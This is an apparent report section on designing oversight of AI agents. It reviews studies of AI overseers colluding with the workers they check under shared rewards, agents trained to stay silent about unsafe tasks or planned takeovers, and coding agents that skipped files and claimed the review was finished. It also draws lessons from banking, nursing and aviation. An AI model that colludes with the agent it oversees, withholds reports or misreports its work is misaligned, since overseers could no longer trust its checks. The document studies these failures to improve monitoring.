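Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different developers, because copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same strategy. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a different model and kept the reward, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs, whereas two new agents of the same mixed types began colluding in only 38 of 90. How often collusion returned depended heavily on the newcomer. Beside a GPT-6-Luna colluder, a DeepSeek newcomer brought collusion back more often than another copy of GPT-6-Luna did, while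 a Gemini newcomer did so slightly less often. A different model may therefore not be a stricter overseer, and a company should test how readily each candidate breaks the rule before it has a partner to learn from.

Wiping the agents' memory has better support, if the wipe is complete. Cahyono tried deleting only their past messages, only their private reflections, or only the reasons they had given for their verdicts. Collusion persisted in eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion, and ended only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages. None of the partial deletions made a real difference for DeepSeek.

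This complicates the idea of erasing an overseer's memory after every check and giving it a history from the logs instead. That history is still a partial memory. It can safely include the worker's past payments, but should probably leave out the overseer's earlier verdicts, its reasons for them and anything the two have said to each other. Even a complete wipe stops collusion only temporarily if the reward remains, since the DeepSeek pairs colluded again in 79% of episodes.

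In one exploratory test, five GPT-6-Luna pairs kept only their most recent episodes in memory after the reward stopped. When they kept two episodes, they stopped colluding at once, and when they kept five episodes, the collusion faded as the rewarded ones dropped out of memory. A short memory might therefore let an overseer stay somewhat familiar with its worker without keeping old habits for long, but five pairs of one model are too few to rely on.

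Among people, the evidence is strongest for paying inspectors separately, although the Gujarat experiment tested this together with random assignment and rechecks. For AI, Idowu and colleagues recommend overseers that have no stake in the agents' main reward. They also recommend that the team training agents to perform well should not decide what counts as suspicious, much as the Gujarat experiment stopped plants from choosing their own auditors.

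Neither experiment with language models tested a dedicated overseer with no reward of its own. Baltaji and Varshney's leader was a player in the game, told to earn points and able to earn more by taking bribes. It also watched four members, not one. Cahyono's agents did the same work that they checked, and they earned points for their verdicts. Both studies therefore suggest what can happen when an overseer has something to gain, a situation that a well-designed pairing would try to avoid.

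An overseer with nothing to gain might still become lenient through familiarity, or because it learns from its own earlier verdicts that nobody objects when it accepts a summary. A small change to Cahyono's environment could test this. Bob would do the work, and Alice would only check it, with no points for either outcome. Half of the Alices would stay with the same Bob, and half would move to a new one after every episode. If the Alices who stayed accepted more unverified work, pairing itself would be making them lenient.

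## Diffusion of responsibility between agent and overseer

An overseer who gains nothing from leniency may still let violations through because she assumes her worker has checked his own payments. He may check them less carefully because he expects her to catch his mistakes. Neither is doing the other a favour, so this isn't collusion. It is usually called diffusion of responsibility, but people use that phrase for three different problems.

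Suppose a worker sends a supplier $12,000 without the company's consent, and his overseer lets the payment through.

- Both may have made less effort than either would have made alone. Psychologists call this *social loafing*.
- Both may feel less answerable for the payment, because each thinks the other shares the blame.
- The company may not know whom to hold to account. The worker says that the overseer approved the payment, and the overseer says that the worker made it.

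In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. He called this "the problem of many hands."

Each problem can occur without the others. An overseer may feel fully responsible and still check badly. Two people may both work hard, and the company may still not know which of them to blame for a mistake. The Soviet order of 1941, which made commander and commissar both fully responsible for a unit, created the problem of many hands whether or not either man put in less effort.

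### When two checkers miss more than one

Suppose one careful checker misses 10% of violations. The company adds a second, both become less careful, and each now misses 35%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, so the company pays for two checkers and catches slightly fewer violations than it did with one.

If two equally good checkers miss violations independently, they beat a single checker that misses 10% only if each misses less than √0.10, or about 32%. Each checker's miss rate can therefore roughly triple before adding the second one does harm. The limit is lower if they tend to miss the same violations.

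A worker and his overseer differ from two checkers because a careless worker commits violations rather than missing them. The payments office had 13 violations a day, of which the overseers missed 2. If the workers became less careful and committed 26, and the overseers became less careful and missed 35% of them, about 9 would get through. That is still fewer than the 13 with no overseers, but the reduction would have shrunk from 11 violations a day to about 4.

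Game theory offers one reason why sensible people might relax. In the *volunteer's dilemma*, everybody in a group benefits if at least one person does a costly job. Suppose each member loses 10 if a violation gets through, and a check that always works costs 2. Somebody working alone will always check. In a group of *n*, each person is willing to skip the check some of the time, and the chance *q* of skipping settles where checking and skipping cost the same:

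2 = 10 × *q*ⁿ⁻¹.

With two people, each skips the check 20% of the time, so 4% of cases go unchecked. With four, each skips it about 58% of the time, and about 12% of cases go unchecked.

Real groups seem to do better than this. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm that each person contributes less often in a larger group, but usually don't show that the job gets done less often.

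Some evidence suggests that diffusion of responsibility contributes to loafing. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment in which 140 people brainstormed in 32 teams. Diffusion of responsibility helped explain why members of larger teams loafed more. But people may also fail to act for other reasons. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) discusses the *bystander effect*, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. After some emergencies, bystanders reported that they hadn't expected anyone else to step in. They may have feared embarrassment, or taken their cue from others who did nothing. Defining an overseer's duties more clearly won't make her bolder if she is afraid of looking foolish over a false alarm.

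### Cockpits and circuit boards

Much of the experimental evidence comes from people working alongside a machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew the aid could be wrong and their other instruments were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Yet over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for those without it.

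Adding a second person did not help in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation hadn't reported and to follow its bad advice. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow bad advice, but they still missed unreported events.

We can't tell from the crews' results whether each person relied on the other or both relied on the machine. Clearer individual duties might help if they relied on each other, but would help less if both trusted the same faulty aid.

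Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested an arrangement closer to an overseer's job. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received images on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those 5, while students working after the robot found 3.3.

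Both groups searched about as much of each image, took about as long, and reported similar effort and a similar sense of responsibility for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot looked at the boards without paying full attention. If so, a company can't detect loafing by timing its overseers or asking whether they feel responsible. But the study was small and could have missed modest differences in time or felt responsibility.

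The robot and the human together still missed far fewer defects than a person working alone. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects and the human found an average of 3.3 of the other five, so together they would have missed about 1.7. People working alone missed about a fifth of all defects, or roughly 19. Without loafing, the team would have missed about 0.8.

People can also loaf when their partner is human. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products, one after the other. Once the second person had seen that the first made almost no errors, he checked less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone. But *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites research in which people worked harder to make up for a poor partner. An overseer may therefore pay the least attention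 to a worker with an excellent record, whose rare violations she most needs to catch.

### Double-checking children's medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a child receives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. They distinguished independent checks, in which the second nurse reaches her own answer without hearing the first nurse's, from primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking, "This is five millilitres, isn't it?"

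Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 3,296 of them, an independent check on only 36, and an incomplete check or none on the other 231. A manager looking at compliance would have seen a success, since nurses completed some kind of double-check on more than 93% of these doses.

For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore doesn't establish that primed checks are useless, and 36 cases are too few to say much about independent checks. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

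Checks can fail even when nurses discuss the step that is wrong. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the nurses' double-checks caught none of the 29 errors that were still correctable when they checked. In 14 of those cases, the check included the incorrect step, but the nurses didn't recognise it as incorrect.

Double-checking seems to have helped when it was optional. Nurses in Westbrook's hospital could decide whether to double-check the remaining 1,577 doses, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, and any errors tended to be less serious. Nurses who ask for a check may want to know whether the dose is right, rather than only wanting a signature, as they may when the check is mandatory. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with, so the check itself may not explain the whole difference.

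*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks, or one fewer error for about every 1,160 medicines. If each check took as long as in Westbrook's hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking, which might be worthwhile for potentially lethal drugs but hardly for vitamins.

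The payments office could make its checks more independent at little cost. The software could show the overseer the invoice and contract and ask how much the company owes, instead of showing her a $9,000 payment to approve. It would then compare her answer with the worker's. She would have to do the calculation rather than simply agree with him.

### The bankers' *Orient Express* defence

Independent checks can improve effort, but they don't settle who answers for a failure. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the three lines of defence had given British banks a false sense of security. The Commission wrote, "Responsibilities have been blurred, accountability diluted", and found that compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the people they checked.

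Some senior bankers avoided blame by saying they hadn't known what was happening, an excuse that gave them a reason not to find out. Others said that everybody had been party to the decision, so no individual was at fault. The commission called this "the Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects commit the murder together.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed assigning every key responsibility in a bank to one named senior person. That person would remain responsible even after delegating the work or leaving the decision to a committee. If regulators successfully took action against the bank, that person would have to show they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The commission also proposed a criminal offence for reckless senior bankers.

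The Senior Managers Regime that followed took effect for banks in March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. But the government dropped the plan to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, so regulators have to prove that a manager acted unreasonably.

In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. The bank, its main supplier and that supplier's subcontractors had all worked on the system. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its supplier properly.

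The fine is evidence that naming people in advance can solve the problem of many hands, though in this case it took five years. It doesn't show whether managers now take more care, and neither would a fall in misconduct since 2016, because British banks also faced new rules on pay and capital after the crisis.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator had no significant effect on how well they did. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable made the pilots careful.

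Naming the overseer can also make her too cautious. If she answers for every violation she misses but not for the payments she wrongly blocks, her safest course is to block anything unusual. The company could avoid this by giving each person a separate duty. The worker would answer for the amount and the account number, and the overseer for checking that the company consented. After a bad payment, the company could then ask which of these was wrong.

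### Can a language model loaf?

A language model can put less effort into a task, and researchers can measure that effort. Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before they act. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher settings often led agents to verify more of their work, but more checking didn't always help. In one task, an agent on its highest setting verified more of its work but deleted part of a project's history it was supposed to preserve, and failed a test it had passed on a lower setting.

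Few studies directly test whether models make less effort because another agent shares the job. The closest is *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026), which covers 22,500 runs with three models. Each model had to find an identification number by linking three facts scattered through distracting text, which also contained a wrong answer. In some runs, the prompt included a statement that one or more other models would review the answer and correct any errors.

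Naming one reviewer usually had little effect on the models' accuracy, although it should have made them careless if they loafed as people do. In eight of nine combinations of model and text, accuracy changed by at most four percentage points. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

Accuracy fell much more widely when the prompt named two reviewers, but that prompt also included the claim that both had agreed on the wrong answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped to between 9% and 43%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell as low as 59%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but they attribute it to the supposed consensus and not to the reviewers' presence, which makes it closer to conformity than to loafing. The reviewers were also fictional, and the experiment tested the model whose work they would check, so it doesn't show whether an overseer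 becomes less careful.

Other research with similar names measures different things. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that extra agents in a debate added little because their answers converged. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), models playing human characters reproduced a classic bystander experiment, but they may only have been imitating what people do in such stories.

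However, models in some experiments checked their partners too often. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models could pay to test a partner before relying on it. In the 32 scenarios where a test wasn't worth its price, a Gemini model bought one 26 times and a Claude Sonnet model 29 times.

Models can also skip work when working alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have finished the review or didn't mention the gap. So a monitor's carelessness doesn't by itself show that responsibility has diffused. To test for diffusion, a company could give copies of one monitor the same records, tell half of them that another monitor had already checked, and compare how much the two groups read and missed.

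### Loafing and silence learnt in training

There is better evidence that models learn to free-ride when developers train them together on a shared reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined a system in which one agent planned how to solve a problem and another did the reasoning. After joint training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank response and left the work to the planner. Instructions not to give trivial answers only partly solved this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free riding among the recurring failures of shared rewards.

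A shared reward can also teach agents not to report each other. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) considers a team that earns *B* for completing an unsafe task, unless one of its *k* witnesses reports it. Auditors sometimes fine agents for staying silent, and the team's expected fines total *D*.

Suppose there are four witnesses, *B* is 1 and *D* is 1.5. If all four stay silent, the team loses 0.5 on average, and if all four report, it loses nothing, so the team should report. But if training has already taught all four to stay silent, an agent that reports alone makes the team lose 1 and avoids only its own expected fine of 0.375, so further training pushes it back towards silence.

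If one set of learnt behaviour controls all the witnesses, and each independently stays silent with probability *p*, the team's expected reward is

*Bpᵏ* − *Dp*.

Reporting becomes the better policy once *D* exceeds *B*. But near *p* = 1, the reward rises with *p* unless *D* exceeds *kB*, so the team can remain stuck in silence until the fines are *k* times as large. For a worker and an overseer who share a policy, the fines may have to be twice as large.

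Training the witnesses separately can help, because once one of them learns to report, the others gain nothing by staying silent. In tests with small neural networks, not language models, Casheekar and Tangirala found that training each task's witnesses separately cut the share of unsafe tasks that went ahead by about 34 percentage points. Only 9 of 48 runs stopped nearly all the unsafe tasks while letting at least 90% of the legitimate ones through.

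Something similar may happen in language models. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on a collective reward. The agents almost always refused to do harm themselves, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a doctored safety report declined. But as training went on, they became less likely to tell humans about a planned takeover or cyberattack. In a third scenario, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect reporting fell because training never rewarded reports to humans, though they didn't test that explanation.

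### Blame among models

It is unclear whether a model can feel responsible. It can assign blame when asked, but its answers may have little to do with how it acts. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents, all running the same Llama model, in a game where partners jointly chose how much risk to take. After each round, every agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

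Like people, the agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, but their gap was less than half as large. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests showed less of this bias. Among the agents, that link disappeared after controlling for how far apart the partners' choices were. A monitor's statement that it accepts full responsibility is therefore not a reliable sign that it will check carefully.

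Agents can also be slow to work out which of them is at fault. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) ran 720 games in which four agents cooked soup together, and in most games one of them had secret instructions to misbehave. When the bad agent kept taking over its teammates' jobs, they at first changed their own roles instead of blaming it. They eventually named it in 88% of those games. Instructing agents to identify whoever was causing trouble helped against the most damaging kind of bad agent, but cut output by 37.5% in teams that had no bad agent.

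Even if the agents identify the right culprit, a model has no pay or career to lose, so the problem of many hands arises among the people who build and configure the models. When a monitor lets a bad payment through, the developer may blame the company's instructions, the person who wrote them may blame whoever set the threshold for blocking payments, and that person may blame the model. The company can prevent some of this blame-shifting by making one employee responsible for each monitor's performance and giving that person the authority to change its threshold or switch the agent off.

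## What a second check adds when errors are shared

Two diligent checkers can still let many violations through because they tend to miss the same ones. The baseline for measuring this effect is what a second check would add if the two checkers made their errors independently.

### Approval by two checkers

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In a chain, every member has to approve a project, while in the other kind any one member can approve it. A chain lets through fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

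Suppose 5% of actions are bad, and each check passes 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. The table gives the results as shares of all actions.

| Rule | Bad actions let through | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1% | 9.5% |
| Two checks, both must approve | 0.2% | 18% |
| Two checks, either can approve | 1.8% | 1% |
| Three checks, two must approve | 0.5% | 2.7% |

Requiring a second approval blocks a further 0.8% of all actions that are bad and a further 8.55% that are good, or about eleven good actions for every bad one. Even if the check took no resources to run, it would be worthwhile only if the harm from a bad action were at least roughly eleven times the benefit of a good one.

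The ratio gets worse when violations are rare. In the payments office, where 1% of actions are violations, a second check of this quality would block about 56 legitimate payments for each violation it stopped. That might still be acceptable if a worker can correct and resend a blocked payment in a few seconds, because the company then loses only a little time, not the value of the payment.

The second checker could instead review only the payments that the first one rejected, and release those that look fine. This has exactly the opposite effect, letting through another 0.8% that are bad and releasing 8.55% that are good. The company should therefore use its second checker this way when a bad payment costs less than eleven times what a good one is worth.

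Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, added committees and the cost of each evaluation. In the example, a majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker. The third checker is needed only when the first two disagree, so each action needs about 2.2 checks on average.

### Misses that both checkers share

Now suppose the errors aren't independent. If each checker misses a share *m* of violations, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a violation is

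*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

When *r* is 0, the misses are independent. When it is 1, the checkers miss exactly the same violations, and the second checker adds nothing. If *m* is 20% and *r* is 0.5, the chance that both miss is 4% + 8% = 12%, three times the 4% it would be if the misses were independent.

The second check now reduces misses by 8 percentage points instead of 16. In general, correlation multiplies the benefit by 1 − *r*. If the checkers' false alarms are equally correlated, the second check also blocks half as many extra good actions, so it still blocks about eleven good actions for each bad one it stops. If the checkers share their misses but not their false alarms, that number rises to about 21.

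A company can estimate *r* by planting violations. Suppose two overseers each miss 20 out of 100. If their errors are independent, they should miss about 4 of the same violations. If they miss 12 of the same ones, *r* is about 0.5.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula for checkers with different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂:

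*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Two checkers together never miss a larger share of violations than the better one misses alone. If one misses 10% of violations and the other 5%, both miss the same violation 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent and 5% of the time when their errors overlap completely. Even when each checker's accuracy is known, the pair's miss rate can therefore differ tenfold depending on how much their errors overlap.

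### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and had three wrong answers per question, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the other, which covered 349 models and usually had nine wrong answers per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

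This measure describes whether two models that are both wrong give the same answer, not how often they are wrong on the same question, so it differs from the *r* in the formula. But it helps explain why a model makes a poor judge of another's work. If a judge would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. In the same study, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

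*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they instead match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For two equally accurate checkers that answer yes or no, this similarity equals *r*. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

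Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

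Models can also overrate their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own actions as safer and more correct than identical actions the prompt doesn't attribute to them. The effect is strongest when the model acts and rates the action in the same turn, and often much weaker when it rates a prepared example. A company that tests a monitor only on prepared examples may therefore overestimate how well the monitor will check its own work.

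### Better models, more similar errors

More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but they share more of the mistakes they do make. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this on both leaderboards, even after controlling for who developed each model. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found shared errors among newer models asked to choose the better of two responses. The open-weight models in the table, which anyone can download, are small.

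| Judges | General test: accuracy | General test: *r* | Safety test: accuracy | Safety test: *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On the general test, the three models in the last row made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On the safety test, a majority vote among them was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge alone.

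Adding judges doesn't solve this. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges. Their main group of ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average *r* of 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. This figure describes how much evidence the votes contain, and doesn't mean 3.5 judges could do the group's job.

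Some of the correlation among accurate judges may come from mistakes in the test's official answers. Suppose 4% of those answers are wrong, and each judge independently makes a real error on about 4% of questions. Each judge will seem wrong about 8% of the time, with a correlation of roughly 0.45 between judges, because they are all marked wrong on the questions with wrong official answers. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the official answers barely changed *r*, but they tested this on the less accurate open-weight judges, for which a few wrong official answers matter much less.

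The correlation also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini in 568 forecasts, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' scores on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A company therefore has to measure *r* for two models on its own cases rather than look it up.

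### Sagan's argument against extra guards

Besides blocking good actions and wasting time, a second check may make a disaster more likely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure in three ways.

One fault can disable every safeguard at once, and any added safeguard may be the source of that fault. Sagan's example was an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes him as writing that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact."

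*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives a version that is easy to calculate. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8%. With four, the engines almost never all fail, but an explosion is more likely, and that chance rises to 3.9%. Boeing used the same kind of reasoning, with far more reliable engines, to argue that two engines were safer for its 777.

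An extra overseer can also become a security risk. In the payments office, a thief could steal the password of an overseer who can release payments, so thirteen such overseers give a thief thirteen more passwords to target. An overseer who can only block payments adds much less of this risk.

**Shirking.** Guards who share a duty may loaf, as some quality inspectors did.

People who feel protected may take more risks. Sagan's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, wanted to postpone it because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. But cold stiffens both seals, and both of them failed.

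Historians disagree about why NASA launched Challenger. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to keep to the schedule, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept abnormal results as normal. Whichever is right, the managers treated two seals as independent when the same cold affected both.

Don Norman, who studies how people use technology, described another danger in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). When safeguards get in the way, the most dedicated workers will find ways around them, such as propping open a locked door. A worker whose overseers block a fifth of his legitimate payments faces a similar temptation.

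### Replies to Sagan

Sagan showed that extra guards can do harm, but not that they usually do. His calculation for shirking assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that nobody had data to support this figure, and tried milder assumptions. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

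| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each new guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column, even under Sagan's assumption. The effect of adding more guards depends almost entirely on how much people shirk, which Bunn proposed measuring with mock attacks.

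He also argued that having more guards can protect against traitors. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could decide the fight, but one among twenty probably couldn't. A larger force can also station two people wherever one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe, as the forces that handle nuclear weapons do.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy has little to do with nuclear security, because one guard usually can't do the whole force's job the way a spare engine can keep an aircraft flying by itself. This is a fair criticism of the analogy with guards, but it applies less to overseers, since one overseer can stop a payment alone.

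Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Common causes of failure made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and worsened the decline. Riskier behaviour did not reduce security by itself, though it left the site more vulnerable to a traitor. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the site's capacity to screen and supervise guards stayed the same as the force grew, so infiltration became easier. A site that expanded its screening along with its guards might avoid the problem.

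Redundancy has a good record in aviation. Airliners depend on it throughout, and Downer notes that they are generally as safe as regulators predict. But he attributes regulators' confidence in new aircraft mainly to long experience with similar designs, not to calculations that multiply small chances of failure together. When redundancy does fail, the failures often have a shared cause. In 1982 a Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it had flown through volcanic ash. It landed safely only because the engines restarted once it dropped below the cloud.

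### A different model

Two copies of the same model can fail on the same input, as two guidance computers did on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. The main computer and its identical backup received the same data, produced a number too large for them to handle, and shut down within milliseconds of each other.

Choosing a second model from another developer seems to reduce shared errors only a little. On the leaderboard with 71 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points. Among the most capable models in Hossain and colleagues' general test, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

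Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. Under another method of reading the models' judgements, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

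The formula shows why the gain is so small. If two checkers each miss 20% of violations, reducing *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 and replacing one checker with another that misses 15% lowers joint misses by about as much. A company should therefore not accept a much less accurate overseer merely because a different developer made it.

A much weaker model can still catch violations that a leading model misses, because it makes different mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, the correlation between a leading model's errors and an open-weight model's was only 0.07. Suppose the error rates in that test also applied to payments. Two leading models that each miss 8% of violations, with an error correlation of 0.56, would both miss about 4.8%. Replacing one with an open-weight model that misses 34% would reduce this to 3.6%. But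 the weaker model would also flag about a third of legitimate payments, so it should only be able to request a closer look, not block payments.

An overseer that is accurate on one kind of error may not be accurate on another. In a small test in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the judge with the best general ability came last at noticing omissions, while the weakest judge overall tied for first. The test had only 50 cases, so the ranking could be partly chance, but the result is still a reason to test overseers on the violations that matter most to the company.

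### Different information or a different kind of check

Giving the second checker different information can help even when switching to a different model does not. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that saw only an answer and found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The error showed only in comparison with a passage the judge hadn't seen. Ten more judges given only the answer would probably have missed it too.

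Aircraft engineers use this method, which Downer calls functional diversity. An aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. The method doesn't make failures fully independent, because a violent storm or damp wiring can affect several instruments. In experiments, different designs for the same job were safer than identical copies, but less safe than they would have been if their errors were independent.

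Parts of a system can also fail together because the same people maintain them. On one Lockheed airliner, the same staff serviced all three engines and left out the oil seals on each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine. A company that buys two monitor models but has one employee write the instructions for both may run the same risk of a shared error.

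A second check of a different kind can still repeat the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and combining the two types brought only small gains. Shared training could explain the overlap, but so could unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human markers, and changing the judge would fix neither of those two problems.

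Gorbett and colleagues also tried reading models' activations instead of their written answers. With this method, 9.1% of false claims got past both checkers in a pair, down from 13.3%. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the checkers' errors were at least as correlated as before.

They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A company could ask two overseers whether a supplier's total for the day is above $10,000 and, separately, whether it is $10,000 or less. If both overseers say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both confidently answer both questions wrong, and those become a larger share of the errors as overseers get more consistent.

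Suppose a thief sends the payments office a forged invoice with a new account number. Two overseers that compare the payment with the invoice will both approve it, whichever models they use. An overseer that compares the payment's account number with the one in the original contract will notice the change. If that overseer then emails the supplier, the thief may answer, because he may have broken into the supplier's email to send the invoice. The overseer should instead call the telephone number in the contract.

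## Where in the hierarchy oversight is worth its cost

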